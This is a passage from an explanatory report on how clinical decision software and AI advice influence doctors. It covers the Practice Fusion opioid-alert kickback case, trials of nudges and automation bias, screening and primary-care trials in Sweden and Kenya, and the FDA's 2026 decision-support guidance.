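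The doctor could fill in the plan from a drop-down menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a pain specialist, and opioid therapy. The opioid therapy entry included "long-acting/extended release" in brackets.

The menu was in alphabetical order, with opioids sixth and not ticked in advance, so a reviewer looking for an obvious trick would not have found one. But it offered extended-release opioids on equal terms with treatments that doctors should try first. A patient with a sprained ankle in March and a toothache in May could trigger the third stage, and the doctor would see a drug meant for severe, continuous pain listed as an ordinary option.

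This was rule-based decision support with fixed thresholds that a doctor could have applied by hand. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) called the scheme an example of artificial intelligence, but the court papers do not describe a model that learned from data or that anyone found hard to understand. The case is an example of undisclosed influence. If Practice Fusion had published all its rules, a careful doctor might have noticed that none of them checked whether the pain was severe, but she still would not have learned who had asked for the opioid entry.

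The doctor might have been able to look up the alert's sponsor. *When sponsored CDS is a crime* (2020), a post on the blog docnotes by a former Allscripts executive who helped write the federal certification rules, explains that certified systems had to let users see who funded an alert. Practice Fusion's alert for Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, named the drug company Genzyme as its sponsor. The blogger did not know whether every sponsored alert carried this information. Even if the pain alert did, its main text, as the blog reproduces it, mentioned no sponsor, and she had little reason to look for one while seeing a patient.

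### What Practice Fusion admitted

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. Of this, the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) required a criminal fine of about $25.4 million and the forfeiture of the $959,700 that the manufacturer had agreed to pay. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including some about falsely certified software that were unrelated to opioids. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy and with taking kickbacks, but agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the agreement.

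| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer paid for the alert, and both companies expected it to increase opioid sales | Admitted |
| The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design it | Admitted |
| It departed from medical guidelines | Admitted |
| It appeared about 230 million times | Admitted |
| Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not | Admitted |
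| It caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions | Not admitted |
| Practice Fusion took kickbacks for 13 other sponsored alert arrangements | Alleged in the civil case |

Under the agreement, Practice Fusion would admit that the alert had caused tens of thousands of prescriptions only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach. The higher prescribing rate does not prove that the alert caused them, because doctors who see many patients in pain would receive more alerts and would also prescribe more opioids even without the alerts. Practice Fusion had told the manufacturer in December 2016 that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids, but that shift could have had other causes. The alert may well have increased prescribing, though neither comparison shows by how much.

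In its civil *Settlement Agreement*, the Department of Justice alleged that sponsors chose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for displaying them, and sometimes wrote the text. No court ruled on these allegations. A sponsored alert can still be medically sound. The docnotes blogger recalls one that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients, was based on good evidence, and led to more vaccinations.

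### Why the scheme was hard to uncover

A lawyer for the manufacturer attended the December 2016 presentation, objected that the alert had not had a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. The Practice Fusion salesman then collected documents for her company's review, but they did not explain the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert ran for another two years.

Federal investigators also struggled, even though they could demand documents. Practice Fusion told them several times that it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit what it had to produce. It began to cooperate only in 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges. The emails were essential evidence because no patient's chart could have shown that a marketing director had edited the treatment menu.

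The 2020 agreement required Practice Fusion to hire an independent overseer for three years. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company could not introduce a sponsored alert until the overseer had approved it. The department's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) also required the overseer to use medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor, and to report twice a year to prosecutors and the company. Practice Fusion had to publish the documents behind the case, and more than 400 of them, including old emails, were made available on a website. But the overseer had to keep non-public information confidential, so the public could learn little about how the company was handling new alerts.

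The overseer later resigned. In 2021 prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, left some of its expenses unpaid, and then failed to replace it. The company denied breaching the agreement. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022), it paid $200,000 and accepted another 11 weeks of supervision, until 13 April 2023, without admitting fault. If the prosecutors were right about access, the overseer had much the same problem as the manufacturer's lawyer, who had to judge the alert from the documents the manufacturer's salesman chose to give her.

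### Where software can shift a decision

Practice Fusion's alert influenced doctors mainly through its triggers and its menu. Other software can do so through defaults, the order of options, or what it leaves out of a summary. The people involved can see different parts of this:

| Design choice | Example | What the clinician sees | What a supervisor sees in the record | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
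| **Trigger** | A chronic pain diagnosis prompts a questionnaire | The alerts that appear, but not those that never do | The completed questionnaire, but perhaps not what prompted it | Extra questions about pain |
| **Threshold** | Two scores of four or more prompt a treatment plan | The alert, but often not the cut-off or who chose it | The scores and the plan, but not the rule connecting them | Usually nothing |
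| **Default** | The box for an intravenous drug is already ticked | The tick, if she notices it | The order, but not whether the doctor chose it or left it alone | The treatment |
| **Order of options** | One company's drug comes first | The list, but not the reason for its order | The chosen drug, but not the list | The chosen drug |
| **Wording** | A menu offers an opioid without adding "for severe pain only" | The words, but not who wrote them | Usually only the final plan | Only what the doctor repeats |
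| **Omission from a summary** | An AI summary leaves out a past addiction | A complete-looking summary, unless she checks the full record | The full record, and the summary if the hospital kept it | Usually not the summary, though she may know the missing fact |

Missing alerts and facts are especially hard to notice. A doctor can disagree with a recommendation to prescribe an opioid, but she doesn't get that chance when the software leaves out a warning. Patients might catch some omissions because they know their own histories, but they rarely see what the doctor is reading.

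AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, can also influence later decisions without anyone noticing, even when they recommend nothing. Suppose a patient mentions both a painful knee and an occasional tightness in her chest, and the draft includes only the knee. Her doctor was in the room and may correct the draft before signing it. But if the doctor misses the omission, the next doctor and the supervisor will both rely on a note that looks complete.

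Reference tools based on language models also choose which studies to mention, which to put first and how confidently to describe them. Some have a business model similar to Practice Fusion's. OpenEvidence, for example, is free for American doctors and sells advertising. A doctor can see a labelled advertisement beside an answer but would struggle to detect a sponsor's influence on the answer itself. A Practice Fusion employee made a similar distinction in 2014, warning a colleague that paying to influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not.

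That is a reason to ask how these companies keep advertising separate from answers, but it isn't evidence that any of them has failed. If one has, investigators might find it harder to prove than they did with Practice Fusion. The pain alert offered every doctor the same nine options, so a single screenshot showed them all. A language model can give two doctors different answers to similar questions, so investigators would need a large sample to establish that the answers favoured a sponsor.

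This report therefore treats the effects of scribes and sponsored answers on treatment as reasonable to suspect but unmeasured. Researchers have measured the effect of a simpler combination of predictions and reminders in a randomised trial.

### A nudge with a better purpose

Many patients with cancer die without a recorded conversation about what they want from their remaining treatment. Doctors often put off these conversations, partly because they overestimate how long patients will live. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could prompt doctors to have the conversations sooner.

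The trial took place in 2019 at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. A machine-learning model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and the clinicians received three kinds of prompt:

- A weekly email told them how many of these conversations they had recorded and how they compared with colleagues.
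- The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk, provided that the risk was at least 10%.
- A text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment reminded them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient or had held one recently.

All the clinics began without this package. Every four weeks, two more groups started to receive it, in random order. The researchers could therefore compare clinics that had the prompts with clinics still waiting for them, which is a much better test than Practice Fusion's comparison of prescriptions over time.

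The share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2% among high-risk patients and from 1.3% to 4.6% overall. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because doctors had got used to thinking about the subject.

The trial cannot show how much of the increase came from the model, because the clinicians received the predictions, emails and texts together, and no group received reminders without predictions. The clinicians had already been getting weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year, so peer comparison alone probably does not explain the increase. The researchers counted conversations from notes in the medical record, so some of the increase may reflect clinicians writing down conversations they would have had anyway.

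In a longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect lasted for at least 40 weeks from the start of the trial. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The prompts made no clear difference to deaths in hospital, intensive care admissions or hospice use.

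The fall in late chemotherapy is encouraging but uncertain. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had received it. With the prompts, the odds of receiving it were about 30% lower in the raw figures but 75% lower in the researchers' adjusted estimate, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how they accounted for differences between clinics and over time. They also did not measure whether patients felt better or less distressed. Earlier research had found such benefits from these conversations, but one prompted by a text message on a busy morning might not be as good.

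### What makes a nudge objectionable?

Influencing the doctor can't be enough to make a nudge wrong. A menu has to list its options in some order, and a hospital that turned off every reminder would also affect care, because doctors would forget things. The opioid alert was much worse than the cancer prompts partly because it served a hidden interest, relied on poor evidence, gave doctors no real chance to resist, and left no record.

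The opioid manufacturer wanted to sell more drugs, and a doctor who knew this would have had good reason to distrust the menu. The cancer researchers wanted doctors to have conversations that the doctors had trained for. But hospitals also have financial interests. Manz and colleagues suggest that their approach could help practices that are paid for performance, and a patient might reasonably want to know if her doctor's employer earned more when she stopped chemotherapy. The researchers published their aims and methods, so an outsider can at least raise the question.

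A nudge can also be objectionable when its purpose is innocent. If a charity had funded the pain alert out of concern for people in pain, the alert would still have offered extended-release opioids to the wrong patients. The sponsored vaccine reminder, by contrast, was medically sound, and naming the sponsor on the screen would have met much of the objection to it.

The evidence for the cancer prompts was much stronger, although the model made many mistakes. About 35% of the patients it classed as high-risk had died by the end of the longer follow-up, and 622 of the 1,417 patients who died had not been in that group. These errors matter less than errors in prompts for extended-release opioids, because an unnecessary course of those drugs can leave a patient addicted. The cancer prompts asked for a conversation about the patient's wishes, which can be useful even if she lives for years.

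Doctors could choose physical therapy from Practice Fusion's menu, and the cancer clinicians could ignore the texts. Even with the texts, about 85% of visits by high-risk patients had no recorded conversation. Being able to choose another option is a weak test of whether a doctor can resist a nudge, because the pain alert passes it. She also needs enough information to recognise when she should resist. The alert had no obvious sign that it was advertising, so she might have trusted it as she would a medical guideline.

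In both cases, an individual patient's record may not have shown the software's influence. A chart could show the opioid prescription without showing who had shaped the menu. In the cancer trial, the researchers could measure the effect of the prompts across thousands of visits because they knew when each clinic began to receive them. But they do not report whether doctors' notes mentioned that a prediction had prompted the conversation, so a supervisor may not have been able to tell whether one had for a particular patient.

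The cancer patients may not have known either. The university's ethics board waived the usual requirement for their consent because it considered the risk minimal. The waiver seems reasonable for a reminder to have a conversation, and telling a patient that software has classed her as likely to die could frighten her for no benefit. But she might wonder why her doctor has suddenly raised the subject, and the doctor should be able to give her an honest answer. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a later trial at a large academic health system, in which researchers planned to send nudges to patients as well as clinicians. This would give patients some chance to prepare for the conversation, and to say they did not want it yet.

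## How much does AI advice change clinicians' decisions?

The cancer trial showed that prompts can change how often doctors hold a particular conversation. It is harder to tell whether software has changed a diagnosis, because a doctor who agrees with it might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can find out by giving similar doctors different advice about the same patients. Most researchers use vignettes, short accounts of real or invented patients, because they know the right answers and can deliberately give wrong advice without harming anyone.

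### An experiment with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model, and three came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

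Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). On these figures, if more than about one prediction in five came from a biased model, the clinicians would have done better with no predictions.

Half of the participants also saw an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that each prediction was based on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so a clinician who studied them had a good reason to distrust the predictions. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with these images, and the 2.3-point improvement over the biased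 predictions alone could easily be due to chance.

A hospital that tested such crude models on its own patients would probably reject them. But the loss from the biased predictions was about four times the gain from the standard ones, so a fairly accurate model could still do net harm if its errors were concentrated among one ward's patients.

### When a language model gives wrong advice

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which might persuade clinicians more than a bare percentage would. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

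Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which should have made them hard to mislead. Each worked through six vignettes and could consult answers from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received answers without errors, and the other received answers with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (7.3 to 20.7).

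According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 30% of the participants did not consult ChatGPT, so the errors probably had a larger effect on the doctors who read them. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. The flawed answers may have led some doctors away from a diagnosis they would have made alone, and these doctors also missed the help that the other group received. That help can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial of 60 doctors with similar training, those with access to GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources. The two trials used different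 cases, so one result can't be subtracted from the other, but the doctors who received flawed answers in the first trial may have done no worse than they would have without AI.

### Automation bias or a shared mistake?

A doctor may agree with a wrong AI prediction because the case is misleading and she would have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) can distinguish this from automation bias because its pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI.

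In a subset of 120 diagnoses, the software displayed a wrong prediction, and the pathologist's final answer matched it 93 times (78%). That rate overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. A correct diagnosis became an incorrect one in only 12.

At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses had been correct without AI, so the 12 losses mean that pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis at least three times in ten when the software contradicted it. Some of those diagnoses may have changed anyway, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice does not always give the same answer. Gains were much more common, with pathologists right with AI and wrong without it in 477 of all 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses.

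A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis to follow wrong AI advice may still have acted sensibly. Suppose the system is right for 95 of every 100 patients like hers, and she is right for 80. If she always followed it, she would make five mistakes instead of 20, although she might have diagnosed a few of those five patients correctly herself. Her reliance is justified if she knows the system's record and has no reason to doubt it in this case. She shows automation bias if she accepts its diagnosis despite having seen a blood test that rules it out. A supervisor who knows only that she followed wrong advice cannot tell whether her reliance was justified.

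### Are experienced doctors harder to mislead?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

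| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Like the ChatGPT trial, this study compared good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap comes from the benefit of the good advice. The first ten suggestions also gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. But the radiologists could see every mammogram themselves, and even the very experienced group rated more than half incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

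Experience did offer some protection against wrong suggestions. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Experts may know enough to recognise bad advice, or they may distrust all advice from software, including good advice. An article from the medical reference service epocrates reports that reluctance to use algorithmic advice is strongest among people with the most expertise. The radiologists' results fit the first explanation slightly better, because the very experienced group did at least as well as the others when the suggestions were right. But these radiologists might have rated most of those mammograms correctly without any suggestion.

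### Does it matter who gives an opinion first?

A doctor who forms her own view before she sees the software's suggestion has something to compare it with. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this improves her decisions.

*Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη παίρνει καλύτερες αποφάσεις από τους γιατρούς* ("AI makes better decisions than doctors"), an article on the Greek news site Flash, reports on research at Stanford University in which doctors scored an average of 85% when a chatbot gave its opinion first, 82% when the doctor gave an opinion first, and 75% when they used conventional resources. Chance could explain the difference between the two chatbot scores. The chatbot was usually right, so doctors who saw its opinion first were mostly seeing good advice, and the result does not show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

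The Stanford researchers also found that the chatbot often shifted its answer towards the doctor's when the doctor went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found the same tendency in 21 language models. Adding helpful notes from expert clinicians made every model more likely to list the correct diagnosis among its top three, while adding misleading notes made every model less likely to do so.

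This makes a language model a poor source of second opinions if the doctor tells it what she thinks. Suppose she suspects pneumonia, types that into the model, and gets a list with pneumonia at the top. She may feel more confident even though the model has partly repeated her own opinion. She could avoid this by settling on her own diagnosis first and giving the model only the patient's findings.

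### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by relying on software too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

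The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, while the physicians used it however they liked. That may explain part of the gap, and the much larger gain among the 60 trained doctors suggests that training helps. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, so if doctors still use good advice as poorly as they did in 2024, they would lose more by ignoring it.

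Combining people with software often gives disappointing results outside medicine too. The epocrates article cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which, when a model was better than the human, the two together did worse than the model alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same studies and attributes part of this result to their design, because most never told participants whether their answers were right. People can hardly learn when to trust a system without that information. The objection is fair, but many doctors also get little feedback. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct.

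In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times), the physician Rajiva Gupta describes an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams, however, outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Gupta does not name the analysis or say what measure of performance it used, so the seven-point figure is only a rough guide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in their review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

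These two findings support different policies. The seven points are some encouragement for a hospital that wants its doctors to do better than they do now. There is much less evidence for keeping a doctor in the process on the assumption that she will catch the software's mistakes.

### How far do vignettes carry over to practice?

The vignette experiments show that wrong advice can change a clinician's answer, but their percentages are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

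These experiments probably exaggerate the total harm from AI advice, because the researchers planted errors far more often than a usable product would make them. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in one experiment and for half of the cases in one ChatGPT group in another. Clinicians reading a vignette also have no real patient who could be harmed by a mistake, and they cannot order another test or ask a colleague.

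But each error may be harder to catch when errors are rare. A radiologist who has seen a system succeed 200 times in a row has less reason to check its next suggestion than one who has just seen it fail twice. Doctors in a busy clinic also have less time than volunteers in an experiment. Real systems tend to fail on unusual cases, where the doctor may be uncertain too, while a researcher can plant an error in an easy case.

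Some researchers have tried to make the experiments more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and it too reported signs of overreliance. But few studies measure patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance.

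### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial with real patients is MASAI, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

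In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) followed the women for up to two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If AI led radiologists to dismiss real tumours, the AI group should have had more of these cancers. It had 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

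This is very good evidence that the AI programme was at least about as safe as the standard one and took much less of the radiologists' time, but weaker evidence that it prevents later cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Some of the extra cancers detected may also be slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed the women, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

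The trial compares two ways of running a screening programme, so it does not measure automation bias. Some radiologists may have dismissed a real tumour because the AI gave the woman a low score. If so, the extra cancers found in other women offset those misses. The overall result is what matters to a woman deciding whether to attend screening.

### Primary care in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients there. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to a tool called AI Consult and compared them with 51 who worked without it. The tool used GPT-4o to read what an officer typed into the record and showed a green,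 yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detected.

Among about 9,300 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. But patients were spread unevenly across clinics and officers. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial could not establish that it did.

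The effect on diagnosis was clearer. Experts reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI (28% to 136%). They also rated the treatment plans and notes more highly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool, also found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, although several of its researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

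However, the experts could judge only what the officers had written down, and the tool commented on those same notes as the officers wrote them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better note-taking rather than better care. For particular conditions, the researchers found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Better diagnoses might also have little effect on patients' outcomes after two weeks, since many common infections clear up whatever the officer does.

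The trial gives unusually direct evidence of reliance because an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. The panel rated 92% of the alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28% of cases.

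In these clinics, officers seem to have ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. The panel may have judged them too harshly, since an officer could have had a reason he did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford the recommended drug. But a hospital that worried only about automation bias would have overlooked the ignored good advice, which may have been the larger problem.

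### Does reliance weaken unaided skill?

Even good advice could do harm if doctors lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. After introducing it, the centres used it for only some colonoscopies, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after.

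Before their centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the software, they found at least one in 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports a fall of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5), which persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign that behaviour had really changed.

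The comparison cannot show that AI caused the change, because other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the later period, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually increases detection, so the doctors may have become less attentive in general, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

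Even if AI caused the fall, the study cannot show that the doctors lost a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the software marking suspicious spots, in which case a reminder might restore their performance. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite earlier work on automation bias and on how hard it is to verify an automated suggestion. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures. The study's researchers call for further studies. A better one would randomly give some doctors the software and test all of them without it at regular intervals.

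If doctors get worse at finding adenomas on their own, human oversight becomes a weaker safeguard, because they also get worse at noticing when the software has missed one.

### Do clinicians notice the influence?

A doctor can report AI's effect on her decision only if she is aware of it, and few experiments have checked whether she is. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a relevant experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Physicians read chest X-rays with written advice, all of it written by humans but labelled as coming either from an AI system or from a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A radiologist who truthfully reports a low opinion of AI advice may therefore still be influenced by it.

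*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and gave the specialist a summary. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' clinical notes which of them had received summaries. They did little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the two sets of notes. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

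It is good evidence against widespread copying, but it doesn't rule out influence on decisions about individual patients. If a summary led one doctor to order a scan and another to skip one, the averages might not change. A doctor who changed her mind because of a summary might also write an ordinary note, as the doctor in the opening hospital case did.

Researchers could test this more directly by randomly varying the advice, asking clinicians after each case whether it had changed their answer, and comparing their replies with the measured effect. If wrong advice changed 15% of answers but clinicians reported a change in only 5%, a hospital could not rely on their memories to reconstruct its decisions. Penda's researchers could instead compare the alerts with what the officers did next.

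## Who supervises clinical AI, and who answers when it misleads?

Doctors who cannot tell when software has influenced them depend on someone else to check it. In the United States, that is normally the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps diagnose and treat patients. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software. The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can check a recommendation themselves do not need the FDA to check the software.

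### The four criteria for exemption

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

- **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor. One blood glucose result is acceptable, but a continuous glucose trace is a pattern.
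- **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
- **Independent review:** it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

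Independent review matters most for opaque systems. The FDA recommends that developers tell users in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it was developed and tested, and on what data. The output should also identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary. If a developer keeps the inputs secret, its software counts as a device and must meet the FDA's device requirements, which gives the developer a strong reason to disclose them.

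The criterion is weak because it depends on what a developer intends to make possible for doctors, even if they never do it. A score with a link to ten pages of test results might qualify even if nobody in the hospital has opened the link. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether its product is exempt, and the FDA may never review that judgment.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

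The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The statute did not change. The guidance is not binding, but developers rely on it to decide whether they need the FDA's permission to sell a product.

One change in the new guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA reads the law as exempting software that offers options, so a program that named one antibiotic would be a device. It would still legally be a device under the new guidance, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion.

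There is a sensible argument for this, since a developer that adds two worse drugs to satisfy a regulator does not make the patient safer when one drug is clearly right. But a doctor who sees only one option may simply accept it, without the comparison that three would require. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate, which is often the question the doctor should be asking.

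The FDA also moved urgency and automation from one criterion to another. In its 2022 guidance, it considered them when deciding whether software supported a doctor's judgment or replaced it. It now considers them when deciding whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, because a doctor who has to act within minutes cannot study that basis. In the 29 January version of the guidance, the FDA deleted some leftover references to time-critical decisions, but several of its examples still cite both criteria.

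The move limits the new discretion by excluding urgent software, which fails the requirement for independent review. For example, the FDA would leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted a cardiovascular event within 24 hours.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The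 disagreement is partly a matter of perspective. Most of the policy is the same, but the change may determine whether a company that sells a single risk score needs clearance.

### One opaque score under these rules

The deterioration score in the opening hospital case showed the doctor a high risk within a day, and nothing else. The FDA would almost certainly regard it as a device. Its own examples of devices include sepsis alerts and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. Publishing the formula would not change this, but a less urgent score could be treated differently:

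| Risk score | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration within a day, inputs hidden | Device | The doctor has little time to check it and nothing to check |
| Deterioration within a day, a published sum of five vital signs | Device | The doctor still has little time |
| Heart disease within ten years, inputs hidden | Device | The doctor has time but nothing to check |
| Heart disease within ten years, with inputs, main reasons and test results shown | Exempt, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | The doctor has the time and the information |

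The third row resembles one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases and described its purpose and intended users. The FDA still considers it a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it uses, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the result.

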